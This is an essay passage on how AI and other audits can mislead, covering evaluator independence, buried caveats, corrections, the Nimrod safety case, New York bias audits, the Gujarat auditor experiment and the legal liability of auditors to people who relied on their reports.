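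The three items missing from the Canadian guidance matter most when the evaluator depends on the developer. Redaction terms vary a good deal. Anthropic told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions, though METR and Redwood had no independent right to do so in their October review. If a report doesn't mention redactions, there may have been none, or the evaluators may not have been free to mention them. Evaluators should therefore also explain what they were allowed to disclose.

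Most reports lack an expiry date, though one is easy to add. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want the conditions behind each conclusion to be listed, and the conclusion to expire or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. There is no agreement yet on how big a change must be to matter. Until there is, a fixed expiry date is a crude but useful safeguard, because readers can apply it without knowing what the developer has changed.

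### A caveat on page 40

A report could include all six facts and most of its readers could still miss them. Suppose the headline is "Independent test finds chatbot safe" and a note on page 40 explains that the test covered only English. If 20,000 people see the headline, one in twenty opens the report, and one in ten of those gets to page 40, 100 people will see the note. The other 19,900 include Spanish speakers who now think somebody has tested the chatbot in Spanish.

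Putting the note on page 1 would help, but it wouldn't make every headline acceptable. A caveat can narrow a headline that is roughly right, as "in English" does for a headline about a test in English, but it can't repair one it contradicts, because a reader who sees both has to guess which the writer meant. The FTC gave a similar warning about advertising in its 1983 policy statement on deception: accurate text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Writers can check for this problem by showing a colleague only the title and first paragraph and asking what the report found. If the body of the report contradicts the answer, they can rewrite the title and first paragraph.

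GPT-4 is an example of how easily accurate caveats get lost. Before OpenAI released the model in 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later separated. OpenAI's system card disclosed that the testers had not had the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). It also said that they would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge its dangerous abilities. Even so, people were confused about whether METR was an auditor, and some of them may never have read the system card. METR had to publish its clarification about GPT-4 and Claude the following year.

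### Correcting a published report

METR was correcting a belief about its work that it had never meant to create, but auditors more often have to act because their own report was wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 2905* applies when an auditor learns after publication of facts that existed on the date of the report and might have changed it. The auditor must find out whether the information is reliable and discuss it with the company. If the information would have changed the report, and people still relying on the report would care, the auditor must get the company to tell them. If the company refuses, the auditor must tell it to stop using the report, and notify regulators and, where practical, people known to be relying on it.

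Suppose a chatbot auditor learns in January that the maker deleted the worst conversations before she drew her sample in October. She has to act, because the deletion had already happened when she signed her opinion. If the maker instead replaces the model in January, her opinion lapses, but she has nothing to correct because it was right about the old version.

Auditors have no general duty to keep investigating after they report. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101 paragraph 99*, an older rule for reports on matters other than accounts, also did not require practitioners to follow later events. This works fairly well for accounts, because a company's profit for 2025 stays the same after the year ends, but it works badly for a chatbot that may change next week. That is another reason for the report to state an end date.

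Under the existing *AS 2901*, an auditor who discovers that she skipped a necessary check must go back and do the work if the omission means she can no longer support her opinion and people are still relying on it. This applies even if nothing suggests that the accounts are wrong. From 15 December 2026, a new version of *AS 2901* will require auditors to respond to deficiencies they find in their published audits unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report. For listed companies, a report's presence in the latest official filing is normally evidence that people are relying on it. Likewise, the health publisher with a lucky figure shouldn't wait for evidence that the figure is false before acting.

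An AI evaluator may not be free to correct or withdraw a report. METR said its early work was not an audit, partly because non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally committed to using its findings when deciding whether to release the models. An evaluator working on those terms would need the developer's permission to warn the public about a serious mistake it later found in the developer's account. Evaluators should therefore negotiate the right to correct or withdraw a report before they start, while they can still decline the work.

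METR's post was a good correction in that it named the mistaken belief, rejected it plainly and gave reasons. METR has since published the terms of its work report by report. But a post on a specialist forum probably missed many of the people who had heard that METR audited GPT-4. A publisher correcting its chatbot page has an easier job, because it can put the correction where the figure was, leave the old figure visible with the date of the change, and write to anyone it knows has quoted the figure. It should start with the hospital whose purchasing committee cited the page.

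## How audits come to be signed without the checking, and how it shows

An auditor who did the checking can correct her report if she can see which part of the work failed. Some audits can't be corrected this way, because the people who signed them never did the checking. In the best-documented cases, they signed because they assumed somebody else had checked, or because they earned their living from clients who wanted a clean report.

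### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most probably after overflowing during air-to-air refuelling. The crew couldn't get to the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

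The danger went back to design decisions from about 1969 onwards. The best chance to catch it came between 2001 and 2005, when the Nimrod got its first safety case. A safety case is a document that lists the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and sets out the argument that somebody has dealt with each one. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's original makers, did most of the work. A project team at the Ministry of Defence completed the safety case, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

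In the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, and the fire hazard around the hot pipe was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't mention how much remained. The Ministry's team accepted the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading any of the reports.

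Haddon-Cave criticised three managers at BAE, three members of the Ministry's team, two people at QinetiQ, and two senior figures who had presided over years of cuts and reorganisation that distracted the Ministry from safety. BAE told reporters that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). But in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it apologised and accepted full responsibility for not following its own procedures properly.

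Much of this happened because almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for 30 years. Clifford's shipowner told himself much the same about his ship. In both cases there had been warnings. The Nimrod's included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. People who already believe the conclusion tend to treat the paperwork as a formality. QinetiQ's signature made this worse because it looked like a second opinion but added no evidence, since nobody behind it had read the safety case.

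Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had played no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Anyone at that meeting could have exposed the problem by asking how many hazards were still open.

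### Safety cases for AI

AI developers now write similar documents. Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 5, for example, relied partly on its earlier judgment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low risk. That reliance may be sound, but the Nimrod's safety case went wrong partly because people trusted a good record. A reviewer should therefore check the evidence for the earlier judgment as well as the comparison between the two models.

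Several of the twelve faults that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases could easily appear in AI ones. Authors gave the answer their customer wanted, and gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The documents then sat on shelves while the aircraft aged. Auditors looked at how a case had been produced, but seldom at whether its argument was good. He found the same complaint in the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice.

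The Nimrod's hazard was a fuel leak next to a hot pipe, which a competent engineer who looked in the right place would have recognised. An AI system, however, may have a dangerous ability or tendency that nobody has thought to put on the list, and a reviewer can't find it by reading the list more carefully. Reviewers still catch a lot by reading, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI speeding up its research.

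Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly, but he wanted them to be short and written with help from the people who run the equipment. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). An AI developer could adopt the most useful part of the idea with almost no effort by stating at the top of each safety case how many hazards it considered and how many remain open.

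### New York's bias audits

QinetiQ didn't do the job it had agreed to do. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an auditor can do everything required and still tell job applicants very little. Employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

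The central calculation is the impact ratio. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 women for an employer, and puts forward 200 of the men (40%) and 100 of the women (20%). The impact ratio for women is

20% ÷ 40% = 0.50.

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors do this for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not for age or disability. Under a common federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city's law sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

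The result also depends on whose data the auditor uses. An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the employer above pools its 1,000 applicants with those of a much larger company, where the tool put forward 1,800 of 4,500 men (40%) and 1,755 of 4,500 women (39%). Altogether, the tool has put forward 2,000 of 5,000 men (40%) and 1,855 of 5,000 women (37.1%), so the impact ratio is about 0.93. That ratio is calculated correctly, but a woman applying to the first employer would read that the tool selects women almost as often as men, when at that employer it selects them half as often.

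Few employers published anything at first. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The rest may not have been breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in decisions for the law to apply. An outsider therefore usually can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

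The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had the same trouble. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that judged the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to his announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the agency struggled most to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which is when applicants most need its help.

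As part of their audit, the Comptroller's staff repeated the agency's own check of 32 companies. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those 17 had not been proved, but the gap is too large to blame on a few borderline cases. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has since committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

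### The allegations against Delve

Brundage and colleagues note that some leading AI developers also undergo SOC 2 audits. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. Many reports cover whether the company's safeguards worked over several months. Business customers often ask for one before they buy software.

Delve is a startup that sells software for preparing these audits. In *Delve*, an anonymous critic called DeepDelver describes working for one of its clients and learning from an email that Delve had exposed clients' audit reports in a public spreadsheet. The sender also claimed that the reports were fraudulent. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes later allegations that audit conclusions were generated before the observation periods ended, and that safeguards were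 marked as effective when evidence was missing, for example about who had access to data. A summary by Development Corporate adds that 99.8% of 494 leaked reports contained the same boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors.

Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what its critic calls pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

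The template defence answers some of the accusations better than others. Accountants use prescribed wording for their opinions, so identical paragraphs prove little, and even a repeated mistake may come from a badly written template. But templates wouldn't explain a conclusion written before the period it covered had ended, because no one could have had the evidence yet. An outsider would need the working papers and their dates to establish whether that happened, and the accusations remain unproven.

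### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The Nimrod and Delve cases do not show whether checks fail because of the people who do them or because of how clients hire them. The best evidence on this comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

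The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and the average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers took 473 plants and assigned about half at random to a new system with four parts:

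- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers went back without warning and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more, and the least accurate earned less.

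Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants still under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect to be checked. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

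Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, which brought false passes down to around 5% of readings. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central fund paid. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the auditors' character, and it counts against the view that auditors can't be impartial once they are close to their clients.

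Plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). This figure partly depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution clearly fell, but air pollution hardly changed. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so only they had much to fear from an honest report.

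Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Paying for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies disagreed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Who pays therefore seems to matter outside pollution too, although a comparison of two agencies is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

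### What would carry over to AI

Repeating a random sample of the work would probably transfer best to AI audits. In the full audit of the medical chatbot, two clinicians read 2,000 conversations for $60,000. Two more could reread a random 400 for $12,000. The maker would have to keep the tested version and the logs available, and the first team would have to keep good records, but neither is very difficult. The main limitation is that a repeat check can catch skipped or invented work but not a badly designed test. If both teams accept the same poor definition of "dangerous advice", they'll agree and both be wrong. This was less of a problem in Gujarat, where auditors had legal limits and a standard way to take each reading.

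Random assignment would be harder for AI, which has only a handful of specialised evaluators, while Gujarat had dozens of firms that could do the same job. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so choosing between them at random would make no sense. A new auditor also needs time to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, so that developers still couldn't choose their auditors, but new auditors wouldn't have to start from scratch every year.

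Central payment would solve only part of the problem, since evaluators that take no money from developers, such as METR, still depend on them for access to their systems. Matching the effect that central payment had in Gujarat would probably require someone other than the developer to decide which evaluators get access, as well as which get paid.

Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of money for audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that use AI in risky settings. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence, but they want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards. The six US companies that promised to hire outside auditors appear set to choose and pay their own, an arrangement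 that worked badly in Gujarat.

The effect of better auditing on behaviour may be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. The worst plants cleaned up because a regulator with real powers was reading the reports. If nothing happens to a developer after a bad audit, better auditing will give the public more accurate information but may not make the models any safer.

### Warning signs

Readers usually can't repeat an audit, but they can look for signs that it wasn't done properly. Each sign in the table could have an innocent explanation, so by itself it is a reason to ask questions, not proof.

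| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on different clients use the same wording | Standards prescribe some of it | Do the descriptions of tests and results match too? |
| The auditor found no exceptions | The client is well run | How often does this auditor find a problem at any client? |
| The report names no tests | The details are confidential | What did the auditor do, how many times, and on which version? |
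| The audit was very quick or very cheap | Software did much of the work | Could anyone do the work described in that time, for that fee? |
| The client chose the criteria | No outside standard exists yet | Would the client also pass a test that it didn't write? |
| Results sit just inside the limit | The client does only what it must | Does a second measurement come out in the same place? |

Some of these signs are much clearer across many reports than in one. Suppose an honest auditor checks 60 safeguards at each client, and each has a 1% chance of failing. A single client will get a clean report about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰), so one clean report is little reason for suspicion. But if the clients are independent of each other, the chance of 20 clean reports in a row is about one in 170,000. Either the clients' safeguards are much more reliable than assumed or the auditor isn't checking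 them thoroughly. Similarly, one chatbot with an audited rate of 0.9% is unremarkable, but if ten makers all advertise "fewer than 1%" and all get audited rates between 0.75% and 0.99%, someone should repeat the tests.

Speed is easier to judge from a single report. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 2,000 conversations, they need about 333 hours together, or just over four weeks of full-time work. A report dated a week after the maker handed over the logs must describe different work or more clinicians. Inspectors sometimes miss even impossible claims. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod safety case to the food safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused a disease outbreak. The plan gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat, and the officials who inspected the butcher didn't notice.

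Seeing a problem with the criteria takes more knowledge. An auditor can truthfully report that a company followed its own safety policy even if the policy asks for almost nothing, so the reader has to look at the policy as well as the verdict. A law can also set criteria that miss what most readers want to know, as one did for New York's bias audits.

If the health publisher sees one of these signs in an audit of the chatbot, it can ask for a small piece of the evidence. It might pick one of the 2,000 conversations and ask the auditor for both clinicians' notes on it, with the patient's details removed. An auditor who did the work should be able to find them in an afternoon. If she says they are confidential, the publisher can ask her to show them to a doctor both sides trust.

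## Liability to people who relied on a false report

If the auditor can't find those notes, a clinic that bought the chatbot because of her report will want its money back. It can sue the maker, but the maker may be bankrupt, so the clinic may also sue the auditor and perhaps the publisher that repeated her conclusion.

Whoever hired the auditor can sue her for breaking their contract. The clinic has no contract with her, so it would normally have to sue for negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of carelessly giving false information that someone justifiably relies on to their loss. Judges have been wary of such claims because a report can reach far more people than its writer had in mind.

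### Thirty-two copies of a balance sheet

In February 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a New York rubber importer. They supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders. The balance sheet put Stern's net worth at about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares, a finance company that had never lent to Stern before, asked for a certified balance sheet, received one of the copies and made a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and Ultramares sued the accountants.

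The opinion in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931) describes how the audit missed the false figure. A junior accountant had worked out that customers owed Stern about $645,000. A Stern employee then wrote another $707,000 of invented sales beneath the total. The accountant included it, assuming someone would verify it later, and a jury could find that nobody did. The seventeen invoices supporting the entry had obvious irregularities, such as missing shipping numbers. The accountants said they had checked about 200 invoices at random, but didn't claim that any of the seventeen was among them.

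Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, agreed that a jury could call this careless. But he held that Ultramares couldn't recover for carelessness, because a single mistake could then expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted an earlier case in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for their mistake, because informing that buyer was the whole purpose of the certificate. Touche, by contrast, had prepared its certificate mainly for Stern, to use as Stern liked.

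However, the court ordered a new trial on whether the accountants had committed fraud, which Cardozo said "includes the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". They had certified that the balance sheet matched the books, and had presented this as a fact they knew. If they had never compared the two, it was no defence that they sincerely believed it, or that a junior employee had skipped the check.

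The chatbot auditor's wording therefore affects who can sue her. If she writes "in our opinion, the rate is below 1%" and is wrong, that is fraud only if she did not genuinely believe it. If she writes "we read 2,000 conversations" and knows that she read 200, she has lied about her own work, and strangers she expected to act on the report may be able to sue.

Cardozo also thought checking a random sample was probably enough for ordinary entries, but not for finding out whether a suspicious entry was real. Similarly, the auditor can estimate a failure rate by sampling the maker's logs, but she can't tell from the sample whether the maker deleted anything first.

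### Accepting responsibility, and refusing it

In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), English judges accepted that people who relied on a careless report could have a claim against whoever made it, even without a contract. An advertising agency wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay for the advertising it had ordered. The agency's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, which replied, without charging, that Easipower was good for its ordinary business engagements. Easipower then went into liquidation, and the agency lost £17,000.

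The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a speaker can owe a duty of care even without a contract. According to the official summary of the case, quoted in Designing Buildings' *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, someone who gives information in the course of business, knowing that the person asking trusts their skill or judgement, must take reasonable care unless they clearly disclaim responsibility. Heller had headed its letter "without responsibility on the part of this bank", so the agency lost.

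Heller gave its reference for free, but that did not decide the case. So an evaluator like METR, which takes no payment from developers, couldn't rely on that alone to protect it from liability in England.

Disclaimers have become less powerful since 1963. Under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury that it negligently causes, and its other disclaimers of negligence have to be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor inspected a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed that its chimneys were unsupported. One later fell through the roof. The buyer had received the report with a disclaimer, but the House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because the surveyor knew that buyers of ordinary houses usually relied on the lender's survey instead of paying for a second one. A small clinic could use the same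 argument against a chatbot auditor, though a hospital chain with its own technical staff would find it harder.

Disclaimers also don't protect a speaker who lied. A statement of the work's limits, such as "We tested only English conversations," helps readers decide how far to trust a report, while a refusal of responsibility, such as "without responsibility," does not. Both could help the auditor in court. The statement of limits could help because a reader who applies an English result to Spanish-speaking patients has not relied on it reasonably. METR's warning that nobody should treat its reviews as robust formal oversight would probably help METR in the same way, though METR wrote it to inform readers.

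### Known readers and known purposes

In the 1980s the investment company Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics manufacturer, and then took it over. Caparo sued Fidelity's auditors, saying it had relied on the audited accounts, which reported a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000.

In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care for its investment decisions. Such a duty exists only if the adviser knows that the information will reach the reader, individually or as a member of an identifiable group, in connection with a particular transaction or type of transaction, and that the reader is very likely to rely on it. Shareholders receive audited accounts so that together they can hold directors to account. Caparo already owned shares, so it was a known reader, but it had used the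 accounts to decide whether to invest.

American courts often apply section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1977. Under that section, a professional who carelessly supplies false information for business decisions is liable to the limited group that the professional means to guide, or knows the client means to guide. The loss must also come from the transaction the professional had in mind or one substantially like it. The professional doesn't have to know the names of the people in the group, so if the chatbot's maker told the auditor that it would show her report to clinics considering a purchase, a clinic she had never heard of could sue. New York's courts require a closer link between accountants and the people who rely on them.

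The Australian ruling on Standard & Poor's, *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), shows how this works for ratings. Local councils in New South Wales had bought complicated notes that the bank ABN Amro created and Standard & Poor's rated AAA, its top rating. The councils lost about 90% of their money in roughly two years. The rating depended on a figure for how much the market behind the notes fluctuated. Standard & Poor's had taken this figure from ABN Amro instead of calculating it, and the true figure was nearly twice as high.

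An appeal court upheld the ruling that Standard & Poor's owed the councils a duty of care and had been careless. Standard & Poor's didn't know which investors would buy the notes, but it knew the bank wanted the rating so that investors would rely on it in deciding whether to buy. The councils lost money by relying on the rating for that purpose, whereas Fidelity's auditors had prepared their report for a different purpose. Investors' possible losses were also limited to what they had paid for the notes.

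Someone who picks a chatbot because of its maker's grade in the AI Safety Index would probably have a weak claim against the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies to inform the public, not to guide any particular purchase. If a maker pays a firm for a safety score to put in the maker's sales brochure, the firm is in much the same position as Standard & Poor's.

### When a false endorsement injures someone

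Courts are more willing to let strangers sue when a false statement leads to injury. In 1966 a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes and slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day. She said she had chosen them because they had the *Good Housekeeping* seal. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised "are good ones". She alleged that its publisher, Hearst, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all, and had taken money for the advertising and the use of the seal.

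In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California appeal court allowed Hanberry's claim for negligent misrepresentation to proceed, holding that the seal implied that Hearst had taken reasonable steps to examine the shoes independently and with some expertise. Hearst argued that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, but the court held that someone who claims superior knowledge of a product can be liable for a careless opinion. It also held that Hearst could not limit its liability to the replacement or refund that the seal promised. The court admitted that public policy influenced it more than how well the claim fitted existing legal categories.

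The court refused to make Hearst liable without fault, because the seal implied at most that someone had tested samples, not every pair sold. It also did not decide whether the shoes were dangerous, since the case had not yet gone to trial.

*Hanberry* applies to people who vouch for a product, not to everyone who prints something about it. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), another California appeal court rejected a reader's claim over a product advertised in the magazine, noting that *Hanberry* was the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for an advertised product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to investigate its accuracy.

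The publisher with the chatbot page falls between the publishers in *Hanberry* and *Winter*. It wrote the sentence itself, so it can't say that it only printed someone else's book. If it also earns a fee for each patient it refers to the chatbot, or writes "our review found", it looks much more like Hearst in *Hanberry*. If it wrote "the maker reports", readers would have little reason to think it had tested anything.

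### The certifier and the breast implants

The French company PIP secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell its implants across the European Union. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory by appointment but had not tested implants or examined PIP's business records. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued the firm for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using approved silicone.

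In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the medical device rules of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from a certifier that failed to do so.

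Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In 2018 France's highest civil court set aside an appeal ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held the firm negligent and liable to some of the women. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

The EU ruling resembles the red-flag rule in *WorldCom*, but certifiers can avoid it more easily, because those who read no records will seldom see a warning sign. TÜV Rheinland's defence also depended on detailed rules about certifiers' duties. AI evaluators have few such rules, so a court would probably ask what a reasonable evaluator would have checked.

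### A buyer, an investor and a cyclist

Suppose the auditor reports that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1% of conversations, when the true rate is 6%. She honestly reported what she found in the 2,000 conversations she read, but carelessly failed to notice that the maker had given her only English ones.

The clinic paid $200,000 for the chatbot and now has to abandon it. If the auditor knew that the maker would use her report to sell to clinics, the clinic would have a good chance under *Caparo* or section 552. Its claim would be much weaker if it found the report online after it had expired, or bought a version she hadn't tested.

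An investor also read the report and bought shares in the maker, and the shares then fell. He would probably lose a claim against the auditor, because she was writing about the chatbot's advice, not the value of the company. The position would be different if the auditor knew that the maker had ordered the report to help it raise money from a particular group of investors. Investors normally sue the company instead. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites a count of 24 US securities class actions over AI in the first nine months of 2026.

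If the auditor had read no conversations, the clinic and perhaps the investor could sue for fraud, a claim open to more people. They would still have to show that she meant or expected people like them to act on what she wrote.

Suppose the chatbot tells one of the clinic's patients that she can safely drive after taking a new sedative, and she falls asleep at the wheel and hits a cyclist. The cyclist may have a better claim against the auditor than the investor does, even though he didn't rely on any report. *Hanberry* quotes section 311 of the *Restatement*, under which a person who negligently gives false information can be liable for physical harm to third persons whom they should expect to be in danger when someone acts on it. The clinic acted on the report when it gave patients the chatbot, and bad medical advice can obviously endanger people other than patients.

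English courts have made a similar distinction. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. Three years earlier, the House of Lords had rejected a claim by cargo owners against a ship classification society, whose surveyor had let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs. The ship sank, and the owners were claiming for their lost cargo, not for an injury.

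The cyclist's main problem would be proving what caused the crash. He would have to show that the clinic would have refused the chatbot if the auditor had reported 6%, and that the patient drove because of the chatbot's answer. The first is quite likely, but proving the second may depend on whether anyone kept the conversation.

### The UK's 2026 statement on AI harms

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI auditor or evaluator is liable for a false report. The best guide in England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), a legal statement from the government-backed UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. It isn't binding, but judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) points out.

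The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes and ordinary negligence law to cover the rest. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks the developer of a specialised tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors doctors would struggle to spot. It thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because people can use such a model for almost anything. By the same reasoning, someone who certifies a medical chatbot for clinics is easier to sue than someone who evaluates the general-purpose model it is built on.

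The taskforce also considered false statements by chatbots. A company is likely to be responsible if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it. England has no case on this yet, but a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. Slaughter and May reports the taskforce's view that someone who simply passes on AI output as AI output, without knowing or believing anything about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. A&O Shearman adds that a provider with a clear disclaimer may still be making implied claims about how it developed or tested the tool. So if a maker's chatbot tells a patient that it has "passed independent testing", a warning that chatbots make mistakes may not protect the maker.

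The taskforce thinks that judges can draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep relevant records, or view the claimant's evidence more favorably. An auditor who has lost her notes may therefore find it harder to prove that she did the work.

### Who pays when several are at fault

Often the developer, the assessor and the publisher have all made mistakes. Suppose a hospital loses $1 million by relying on the false rate, and a court decides that the developer is 60% to blame, the assessor 30% and the publisher 10%. Under joint liability, the hospital can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. Under proportionate liability, each owes the hospital only its own share.

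The choice makes no difference if everyone can pay. It matters a great deal if the maker is bankrupt.

| Who can pay | Joint liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Maker $600,000, auditor $300,000, publisher $100,000; the hospital recovers everything | The same |
| The maker is bankrupt | Auditor $750,000, publisher $250,000; the hospital recovers everything | Auditor $300,000, publisher $100,000; the hospital loses $600,000 |
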